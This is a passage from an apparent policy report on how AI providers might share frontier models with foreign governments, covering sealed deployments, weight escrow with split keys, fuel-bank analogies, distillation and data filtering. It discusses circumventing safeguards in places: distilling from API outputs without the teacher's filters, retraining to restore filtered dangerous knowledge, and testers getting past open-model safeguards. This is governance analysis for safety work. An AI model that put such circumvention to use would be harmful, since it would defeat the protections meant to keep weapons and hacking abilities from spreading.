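The ministry would have its own complaints about a filter. Anthropic could adjust Fable 5's new classifier centrally if it blocked too much, but a filter inside the seal would keep its faults until the next update. The ministry would also want to inspect the filter's rules, while the provider would want to hide them because reading them would make them easier to get round. If the filter were a sealed AI model, the ministry could only test it from outside, so it could never quite rule out that the provider had made the filter block some topics for political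 convenience.

*Logs held by a third party* would preserve the evidence without giving it to the provider. The sealed program could encrypt a record of every exchange and send it to the third party. The key could be split among, for example, three judges, one chosen by each side and one chosen jointly, so that any two could open the logs if there were good grounds for suspicion. This would discourage misuse and help an investigation, but it wouldn't prevent the first incident.

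The program would also need proof that the custodian had received the logs, because otherwise the ministry could block them. But if the program answered questions only with a receipt, the custodian could turn the model off by not sending one. A grace period of perhaps thirty days would delay the shutdown, but it would also give the ministry thirty days to misuse the model and then destroy the record.

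A hospital system might accept such a log, but a defence ministry almost certainly wouldn't. The ministry's questions show what it knows and is planning, and a foreign intelligence service would try very hard to steal the log. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. The openness that would show a state's good behaviour also makes the state less secure, or at least the state believes it does.

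The mildest remedy is for the sealed program to send the provider only monthly totals of the requests its filter flagged in each category. If the ministry makes 100,000 requests a day and the filter wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, there would be about 3,000 false alarms a month. Ten dangerous requests would raise that total by only ten, while chance alone would often move it by more than 50. The provider would therefore notice if the ministry started using the model for cyberattacks all day, but not if it did so occasionally.

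Even totals can reveal secrets. If a defence ministry's count for computer security tripled in one week, a foreign analyst would have a good idea of what to look for next. Reporting once a year, or reporting only that a total had passed an agreed level, would hide more, but the provider would also get less information and get it later.

A provider might therefore accept summaries from a health ministry but refuse an intelligence agency. Both could have the same hardware, though, and the ministry might lend its machine to the agency. To guard against this, the provider would need either a way to control who sends the questions, such as personal keys for staff, or to offer every recipient only a model that it would trust the agency with.

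### Black boxes in uranium plants

States already share one dangerous technology, the gas centrifuge, in sealed form. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to increase the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so countries that know how to build them guard the designs closely.

The Enrichment Technology Company, owned jointly by the British-Dutch-German company Urenco and the French company Orano, supplies centrifuges as "black boxes". The plant's operator runs the machines and sells the enriched uranium, but doesn't get the knowledge needed to make them. The company has equipped a French plant at Tricastin and an American one at Eunice, New Mexico, on these terms. Treaties with the United States (1992) and France (2005) support the arrangement.

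The arrangement shows that even powerful states will rely on sealed foreign machines in a strategic industry for many years, if a treaty settles the terms. It also shows that suppliers back up the casing with security-cleared staff, secrecy laws and agreements between governments.

It is weak evidence that a seal can defeat a determined host. France and the United States are allies of the supplying countries and had nuclear weapons and enrichment technology of their own long before the centrifuges arrived, so they had little reason to break in. China would be a harder case. Russia supplied it with centrifuge plants from the 1990s, and China later built its own centrifuges, but it is unclear from public evidence how much it learned from the Russian machines.

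In the best-known theft of centrifuge technology, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs in the 1970s from the Dutch subcontractor he worked for, not from a black box. Versions of those designs later reached Iran, Libya and North Korea. A provider that worries only about the ministry's building could likewise lose its weights through an employee or a supplier at home.

Centrifuges are also much harder to copy than weights. Someone who breaks the seal on a centrifuge can see its parts, but still needs special materials, precise machining and years of practice to make thousands that work. If breaking a model's seal exposes readable weights, whoever broke it has the whole model and needs only chips to run it.

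Misuse is also easier to detect with centrifuges than with AI models. The seal doesn't prevent it, since an operator could rearrange a plant to make bomb material without opening any of the machines. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore weigh the uranium that enters and leaves, test samples, and visit the centrifuge halls at short notice. In the early 1980s the countries with the technology worked out procedures for these visits that protect the designs. The inspectors don't need to see inside the machines because they can measure the proportion of uranium-235, which is far higher in bomb material than in reactor fuel. Nobody can measure a model's answers in that way, because the same description of a software flaw could help a hospital repair its servers or help an intelligence service break into another country's.

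## What would holding the weights in escrow achieve?

A sealed copy in the health ministry's basement may keep running after the provider cuts the connection, but the government might break the seal to get at the weights. Weight escrow would instead give the copy to a third party, who would use it only after an agreed event, such as the provider ending its service. No developer appears to have placed a frontier model in escrow for a foreign state or published a detailed plan for doing so. The closest evidence comes from similar arrangements for ordinary software and nuclear fuel.

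### How companies put source code in escrow

Customers usually receive software as object code, which they can run but can't repair. Repairs require the source code, the human-readable form that programmers write. DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing* (2013), a training course from the US Defense Department's software-buying programme, describes the usual remedy. The software company deposits its source code, and later updates, with an independent escrow agent. The agent passes the code to the customer if the company closes, stays in bankruptcy proceedings for more than 60 days, changes owner or seriously breaks the contract. The customer may then use the code to maintain its own systems, but not to start a rival business.

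When a customer asks for the code, the agent doesn't investigate whether the request is justified. In an interview published as Escode's *IDG research*, an executive and a lawyer who worked on escrow for the American company Iron Mountain say the agent first contacts the software company. If the company doesn't object, the customer gets the code. If it objects, the agent generally waits for joint instructions from both sides or an order from an arbitrator or judge.

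Releases seem to be rare, and Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, gave this as one reason to think that escrow might be unnecessary. The Escode interview describes two releases. In one, a publisher took over a program after its developer ran out of money, and hired some of the developer's engineers to continue the work. In the other, a healthcare organisation took over an information system after the developer's new owner stopped supporting it. The ministry is worried about a different case, in which a government forbids a healthy supplier to serve the customer.

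Software escrow deposits are often faulty. According to Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed more input from programmers. Iron Mountain sold deposit-checking services, so it had a reason to publish alarming figures, but the fault is easy to believe because developers often forgot to include build instructions or other companies' tools. The cheapest checks only confirm that the files open, while the most thorough rebuild the program and test it.

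Some escrow companies now cover AI. Escode's *What is software escrow* lists a service for model weights and the settings needed to rebuild a system. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* describes one that starts at $599 a month, with daily copies and monthly checks. However, Codekeeper's customers can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. The ministry could protect its prompts, software and any tuned model it owned, but only Anthropic could deposit Fable.

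Anthropic would have little commercial reason to put its weights in escrow. Escrow suits a small supplier that has to reassure a large customer, and the Defense Department's course associates it with young companies and custom software. A frontier developer can usually find other customers. If weight escrow ever happens, it will probably be because governments negotiated it, perhaps as one of the concessions needed to secure a training cap.

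### Three ways to hold a frontier model

*Release to the recipient* most closely resembles software escrow. The provider deposits readable weights with a custodian, who hands them to the ministry if the provider stops serving the ministry. The ministry then runs the model on its own machines.

*A standby service* keeps the weights with the custodian. If the provider stops running the model, the custodian runs it instead, and the ministry sends its clinic reports there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would promote access to AI and check that states follow safety rules. Such an agency would be an obvious candidate for custodian.

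With *a split key*, the provider encrypts the weights and divides the key among several parties, so that nobody can run the model until enough of them agree. The encrypted file could be stored anywhere, even in the ministry. The nearest published idea is "model locking", which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as a way to slow the release of new models. AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and the developer couldn't use the weights outside authorised environments until an oversight body granted a key. Escrow would instead use a similar lock to ensure that a recipient could get a model when it needed one.

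### Splitting a key among five holders

The provider could split the key among five holders using threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders can recover the key, while any two holders together learn nothing about it. If the provider instead cut the key into five pieces, losing one piece would make the file useless.

The method works because it takes three points to determine a parabola. The provider hides the secret as the height of a parabola at *x* = 0 and gives each holder the height at one other point.

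Suppose the secret is 7. The provider picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and writes

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

| Holder (x) | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 |
| 4 | 51 | 7 |
| 5 | 72 | 6 |

If holders 1, 2 and 3 pool their shares, they can use a rule that is true of every parabola:

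f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3)

This gives 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26. Adding 33, which changes nothing because it is a multiple of 11, gives 7. Any other three holders get the same answer with different multipliers.

Now suppose only holders 1 and 2 meet. They can fill in their own shares, which leaves f(0) = f(3) − 27, or f(3) + 6 modulo 11. But they don't know f(3), and each possible value gives a different secret.

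| If holder 3's share were | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the secret would be | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Every number from 0 to 10 appears once in the bottom row. Because the provider chose 3 and 2 at random, the two shares don't make any of these secrets more likely than before. A real key is 256 bits long, so the provider would use a very large prime instead of 11, but the argument is the same. Each share would be only about 32 bytes long.

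Who the holders are matters more than how many must agree. Suppose three of five holders must agree, with one named by the provider's government, one by the ministry's government, and one by each of three neutral states. If the provider's holder always refuses and the ministry's always agrees, two of the three neutral holders must agree for anyone to use the model. The scheme is also unlikely to fail because holders are unreachable. If each holder were unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, three or more would be unreachable at once only about 0.1% of the time.

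A powerful government could pressure all three neutral states at once, though, and if it persuaded two of them, the file would stay locked. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which considers using split keys to reveal who is behind an anonymous AI agent, raises the same concern about holders that one state appoints, whose independence it calls "institutional, not mathematical". It also warns that many institutions would have to manage, replace and recover keys together, and that legitimate requests would fail when too few holders were available. Regular rehearsals with the key to a harmless file would at least show whether the holders could still unlock it.

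Once three holders combine their shares, the computer they use contains the whole key. To keep the key from that computer's owner, the holders could send their shares to a trusted execution environment and rebuild the key there. If the machine running that environment is in the ministry's building, the ministry has a sealed on-premises deployment, with the same doubts about whether the seal would hold.

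### Who decides that the provider has stopped serving?

A custodian could easily check whether a service is working by sending it a test request every hour, but would find it harder to judge why the service had stopped. The provider might be obeying an order like the one of June 2026, or it might have caught the ministry's account being used to attack a neighbour's power grid. If every cut-off released the weights automatically, a provider couldn't stop a recipient's misuse without permanently giving that recipient the model. A government that wanted the weights would also have a reason to provoke a cut-off.

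Arbitrators could look into the reasons, but that takes time. When the software company Exari and its customer Amazon disagreed about whether Exari had broken its obligations, a US federal court first had to decide in 2015 whether the dispute belonged in court or in arbitration, because the licence and the escrow agreement had different rules. The June suspension would probably have ended before a tribunal heard the case.

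A standby service handles a disputed suspension better than a release of weights. The custodian could start answering the ministry's requests after, say, three days without service, and stop if the arbitrators found that the provider had been right to cut it off. A mistake would last a few weeks rather than for ever. The custodian should release readable weights only after a final ruling, so releasing them is a poor remedy for short suspensions.

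The provider could also make the service worse without ending it, by lowering the ministry's rate limit or sending more of the ministry's requests to a weaker model. The agreement would therefore need to guarantee a minimum number of requests a day and a minimum score on test questions the provider hadn't seen.

The provider's government would be the hardest party to bind, because it could order the provider, and any custodian on its territory, not to cooperate. The weights or the key shares would have to be beyond its reach before a dispute began, so it would have to let them leave its territory. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access when the June controls ended. The department is unlikely to give up that power without getting much in return.

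Morgan Lewis (2014), an American law firm, advises software customers to have the supplier "hereby grant" the right to use escrowed code after a release, rather than promise that it "shall grant" it. A right that already exists is easier to defend if the supplier goes bankrupt. A treaty could likewise give the ministry its right on the day of signing, so that nobody would have to issue a new permit during a dispute. The provider's government could still break the treaty, but it would have to do so openly.

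### A complete and current deposit

Weights alone don't reproduce a service. The custodian also needs the program that runs the model, the software that divides text into tokens, the provider's standing instructions and its filters. A developer could forget to deposit any of these, just as software companies forgot to deposit their build instructions. The best check is for the custodian to run the deposited copy, put the same questions to it and to the live service, and compare the answers.

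Between such tests, the custodian could prove cheaply that it still has the file. *Proof of retention*, a blog post about preserving retired models, describes a method in which the holder regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that its file matches a registered fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights. The post estimates that storing a model of several terabytes, including backup copies, would cost about $10,000 over thirty years. But a holder could register a file full of zeros and still pass every check, so an auditor has to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belongs to the real model.

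A deposit loses value quickly because frontier developers release new models every few months. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 follow the best closed ones closely enough that a year-old deposit could easily be worse than a model the ministry could download for free. The provider would have to make a new deposit with every major release, but would prefer to wait. A six-month delay would make the deposit less tempting to thieves, but would also remove much of what the recipient was bargaining for.

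The model also stops improving once the provider stops cooperating. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, a custodian with capable engineers could add a filter to its standby service. Each ministry that had received readable weights would have to do this for itself, and some wouldn't want to.

### Chips and engineers

A recipient can't do much with released weights unless it can run them. In ACC's *Placing SaaS escrow*, a discussion among company lawyers, one lawyer reported refusing customers' requests for escrow of software that the lawyer's company hosted, because it was "nearly impossible" for anyone else to run it properly. That lawyer was defending a supplier's interests, and independent companies do run open-weight models that they didn't build. But they do it every day, with their own chips and experienced staff, while a ministry that had always used an API would be trying it for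 the first time during a crisis.

To run the released weights, the ministry would have to keep enough chips idle or take them from other work. If a training cap came with the remote switch that MIRI's draft treaty allows, the United States and China could turn those chips off. A promise to release the weights would then be of little use, so the treaty would have to protect both the release and access to the chips.

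With a standby service, the custodian provides the chips. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $25 million, and the custodian would have to replace them every few years. In normal times it could rent them out, on condition that customers give them up at short notice. Codekeeper already sells a similar plan for ordinary AI applications, which keeps a failed supplier's hosting paid for and running for an agreed period.

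The custodian would struggle if all its members needed the model at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses with modest reserves because they rarely burn down on the same day, but the June order cut off every foreign country on the same evening. A custodian with enough chips for a tenth of its members' normal use would have to ration them, presumably serving hospitals before tax offices. The members would do well to agree on these priorities beforehand.

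### What remains when the dispute ends

If the June suspension had released readable weights, the ministry would have kept a frontier model permanently because of an interruption of less than three weeks. According to Toh and Jain, the holder of such a copy can, for example, compress the model to run more cheaply, build it into an autonomous agent or pass it on, all without the developer's help or knowledge. The provider could mark each recipient's copy differently. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes watermarks in the weights that are meant to identify a copy even after someone has modified it. A watermark might show which government had leaked the model, and fear of discovery might make governments more careful, but the provider couldn't get a leaked model back.

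After a standby service ends, its user keeps only the model's answers. With a split key, the key holders can shut the model down after use if they send the key only to the custodian's machines. They lose that ability if they send it to the ministry in readable form, because the ministry can keep a copy of the 32-byte key.

Escrow also creates another copy of the weights that thieves could steal, long before anyone needs it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Even the most advanced systems built on trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A custodian holding several companies' newest models would be one of the world's most attractive targets and would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

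A split key gives the best protection while the deposit is not in use, since a thief would need the encrypted file and three shares from different countries. The holders can also replace their shares periodically without changing the key, so that shares stolen before a replacement can't be combined with new ones. A standby service needs a copy that the custodian can start within days and test regularly, which exposes the weights more often. The two designs work well together. The custodian could keep the encrypted file next to its chips, and the holders could release the key only to those chips, for each test and each emergency.

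### The IAEA's uranium bank

States have already set up a reserve for countries that depend on foreign suppliers of a dangerous technology. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million towards a stock of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for most nuclear fuel. NTI meant the stock for countries that had chosen to buy fuel abroad and so had no enrichment plants. A state that gave up training its own frontier models would be in a similar position.

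The IAEA owns and controls the bank's 90-tonne stock, which it keeps at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. This is enough for one full load of fuel for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three of the partial reloads that keep one going, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. Donors gave $150 million, enough to run the bank for an estimated 20 years, according to NucNet.

A country can apply for uranium from the bank if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a power plant and it can't obtain uranium from the market, another state or anywhere else. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check its nuclear material. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest report that the country hasn't diverted any declared material, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any safeguards problem with the country. The IAEA's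 Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for power reactors. It can't enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement.

The Director General looks at whether the country has lost its supply and whether it has kept its own promises. Nobody has to prove that the supplier did anything wrong, which removes the argument most likely to delay a release from software escrow. A bank for weights could apply both tests by requiring that the recipient had lost service and had no adequate substitute, was complying with the training cap, and was not under investigation for misusing a model.

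By August 2024 no country had asked for any of the uranium, according to the plant's operator (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024, citing the news agency Kazinform). The bank's rules have therefore never been tested in a real dispute. Perhaps countries made no requests because the market worked well enough, or because the bank's existence discouraged suppliers from withholding fuel to apply political pressure. Countries also have other fallbacks, including a Russian reserve at Angarsk and a British guarantee of enrichment services (NEI Magazine, *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*). Buyers of frontier AI have fewer alternatives, so they might use a similar bank more.

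The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019, thirteen years after NTI's offer. On the same timetable, a bank for weights proposed today would open in 2039.

Uranium also suits a bank better than weights do. It keeps for decades, while a deposited model may be out of date within a year. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a country that drew on the bank would have to return to its suppliers within a few years, which would leave them some influence over it. Weights don't run out, but the answers from a standby service are more like fuel, because the ministry needs new ones every day and the custodian can stop supplying them.

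## Does sharing a smaller distilled model limit what spreads?

A provider that refuses to put its frontier model in escrow may still give the health ministry a distilled one, a small "student" trained to imitate the large "teacher". The ministry could keep the student permanently. If the student leaked, other people would get only its abilities. How much that protects anyone depends on how much less capable the student is than the teacher, and on how soon everyone else can download a model as good as the student.

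### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a clinic report describes fever and chills, and the next word is the diagnosis. The teacher might score "malaria" at 4, "typhoid" at 2 and "asthma" at −2. If a token's score is *z*, its probability *p* is

p = e^(z/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

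*T* is the temperature, a number that the developer chooses. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

| Temperature | Malaria | Typhoid | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The student would learn only the right answer from the single word "malaria". The probabilities also show it that typhoid is a reasonable second guess and asthma a poor one. At temperature 1, the unlikely answers have probabilities too small to affect the training much, so developers often raise the temperature to give them more weight.

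Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = T² × Σ p ln(p/q)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, both use the same temperature, and Σ means adding up over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. At temperature 1, a student that gave the three words 60%, 10% and 30% would have a loss of about 0.35, nearly all of it because it was too unsure about malaria. The factor T² makes up for the smaller adjustments that evened-out probabilities would otherwise cause. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described this method in 2015.

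The method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. That suits a provider distilling its own model. An outsider can't easily use the method, because the provider can decline to send those probabilities through its API.

### Training on the teacher's written answers

An outsider who has only the teacher's answers can train a student on them. Training treats each token the teacher wrote as the correct one and uses the same error, −ln *p*, that a fine-tuning service uses for the ministry's examples. A single token carries much less information than a full set of probabilities, so the student needs more text, but anyone with an API account can collect it.

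This lets others distill a model without its owner's consent. A provider that makes the student itself chooses the student's size, decides which subjects to leave out and tests the result before handing it over. It controls none of this when somebody else makes a student from API answers, and it may never see that student. The student will also lack the filters that screened the teacher's answers, unless its maker adds new ones.

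DeepSeek published a good example of an authorised family in January 2025. It used its large model R1 to help write about 800,000 examples, trained six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, and released the weights of all of them. DeepSeek reported these scores for R1 and three of the students, in per cent:

| Model | Weights | Standard maths problems (MATH-500) | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
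|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept 87% of R1's science score with about a twentieth of the weights. The smallest student could still solve most standard maths problems, but its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test. Smaller students seem to lose the hardest reasoning and the rarer facts first. That could suit a provider that wants to share routine skills and withhold expert ones, but none of these tests measures whether a student can read a clinic report in Amharic.

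### What a small model from 2026 would have been worth

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability, which allows a comparison of more recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scores 156.1. Of its two smaller versions, mini scores 148.7 and nano scores 146.2. OpenAI doesn't publish how it makes its smaller models, so they may not be distilled in the strict sense, but they show how much ability a leading developer gives up to make a model smaller.

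GPT-5.4 mini scores about the same as the full-size GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released seven months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two could be equal. A provider that shares its newest small model may therefore be sharing something close to last year's flagship.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. If OpenAI had given the ministry GPT-5.4 mini in March, within weeks the ministry could have downloaded a model that was probably at least as good. GPT-5.4 mini might still have been worth having, because a smaller model needs fewer chips. But if it had spread beyond the ministry, it would have added little to what people could already do.

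### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. As of 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind their best models is probably longer.

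The gap is wider for hacking, which matters more to a provider worried about what might spread. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July, compared models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks. Taking over one of these networks required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and got as far into that network as one released almost seven months before it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for its successor, GLM-5.3.

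| Comparison | Leading open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Several | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| The same, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, a separate index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A provider has little room to share a student that is both useful and safe. If the student is more than about three months behind the frontier in general ability, the ministry can download something better. A more capable student would spread new abilities if it leaked, though only a few weeks or months early. The provider has more room with a government that won't run Chinese models, because the best downloadable American model is almost six months behind.

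A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

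The lag could also grow. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. A training cap would probably increase the lag more. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, almost six times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If nobody could train new open models of that size, a student from a provider might stay ahead of the free alternatives for years, which would make it more valuable to the ministry and more damaging to lose.

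### How quickly a withheld ability becomes cheap

A provider that withholds an ability because only a very expensive model has it cannot assume for long that few people could afford to misuse that ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

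One of their examples is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, the science test in the table of DeepSeek's student models. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question, so the cost had fallen 725-fold.

If prices fall 13-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 on today's best model would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Prices usually fall fastest at the beginning, by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance and by 32% a quarter two years later. A provider that hands over a weaker model is almost certainly wrong to expect the missing abilities to stay expensive for five years.

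Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another. It also quotes a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for token prices, depending on the level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their own figures as exact.

Price is also an imperfect guide to a model's size, because a company can cut its price when it has better chips or accepts smaller profits. Only a smaller model makes it easier for a thief or a poor state to run a copy. More direct evidence comes from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the best open models that can run on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Abilities withheld today may therefore be available on an ordinary desktop computer within about a year.

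Withholding it still has some value. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can repair systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Four to seven months is enough to fix a known flaw in a hospital's software, but not to replace old equipment that nobody can update.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A provider could also try to make a student model that performs well at most things but lacks specific knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. It can remove the relevant text before training (filtering) or try to suppress the knowledge in a finished model (unlearning). Because the recipient can retrain the weights, either method has to withstand attempts to restore that knowledge.

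*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews evidence that most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. This is a reason to expect filtering the training data to last longer, since it acts before the model has learned anything.

The main test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the research group EleutherAI and by AISI. It trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model's training text was unfiltered. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which restored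 the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered ones on these questions but just as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

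This is a large improvement, but a state could do much more tampering than the researchers tried. They used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the amount in the original training run. Training a model of this size on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual formula, roughly 1/800 of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report. The experiment therefore shows that casual users would struggle to undo the filtering, but not that a determined government laboratory would.

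The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one answered about half the questions correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing. Filtering removes what a model remembers, but the model can still reason about information it gets from elsewhere. None of the defences in the study, alone or together, withstood the strongest attacks.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering last longer. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1 billion weights. First they filtered out the most medical fifth of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured the protection by counting how many tokens of medical text a model had to be trained on before it predicted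 such text as well as one trained on unfiltered text.

| Protection, in the largest model | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. This is encouraging because a real student model would be larger still. But 2 million tokens is only about 20 novels, and on medical exam questions, the suppressed model was no better protected by the end of the longest test than one with individual tokens filtered out.

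These numbers aren't comparable to the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study. They are counts of the text a model needed to reach a fixed level of predictive performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of text and then tested them with questions. The two studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes.

Filtering training data has also worked in specialised models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 3 billion weights that were trained on proteins instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but no worse on other proteins. However, the paper calls robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

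Distillation may itself help limit what spreads. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues suppressed knowledge in a teacher model and then trained a fresh student model on its outputs. The student learned the teacher's visible behaviour but mostly not the suppressed knowledge, so the suppression was harder to reverse in the student than in the teacher. Their experiments also used small models. A provider relying on this method would have to screen the teacher's answers carefully, because the student would learn anything dangerous they contained.

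Filtering may remove knowledge that a health ministry needs. A list of suspicious biological terms will catch papers on cholera and Ebola, diseases the ministry needs its model to recognise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard useful material. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model, the error on biology questions rose about a seventh as much as the error on medical ones. That loss is modest for most users, but the ministry should test a filtered student model on its own clinic reports before accepting it.

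Hacking skills are probably harder to leave out of a distilled model than biology knowledge. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has most of the skills needed to exploit one, so removing all of those skills would make it a poor programming assistant.

### The case for handing weights over, and the case against

With readable weights, the ministry could do everything that a fine-tuning service or a sealed copy allows, and much more. It could retrain the student on every clinic report since 1990, study its internals, shrink it to run on a laptop in a village without internet access, and share the result with a neighbouring country if the licence allowed. AISI adds that users of open weights pay only for computing, and that the provider can't change or retire the model.

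Some communities already rely on their own models, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A broadcaster in northern New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

The argument against sharing a distilled model is that the provider can never recall the weights or monitor their use. Safeguards built into the model give little reassurance, since AISI's testers found that those in recent open models barely hindered them. Legal terms don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

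A provider could give a student model to one ministry under contract instead of publishing it. That would delay its spread, and the provider would know whom to blame for a leak. But Meta's first LLaMA leaked despite similar precautions, so a provider should only hand over a student it would be willing to see published.

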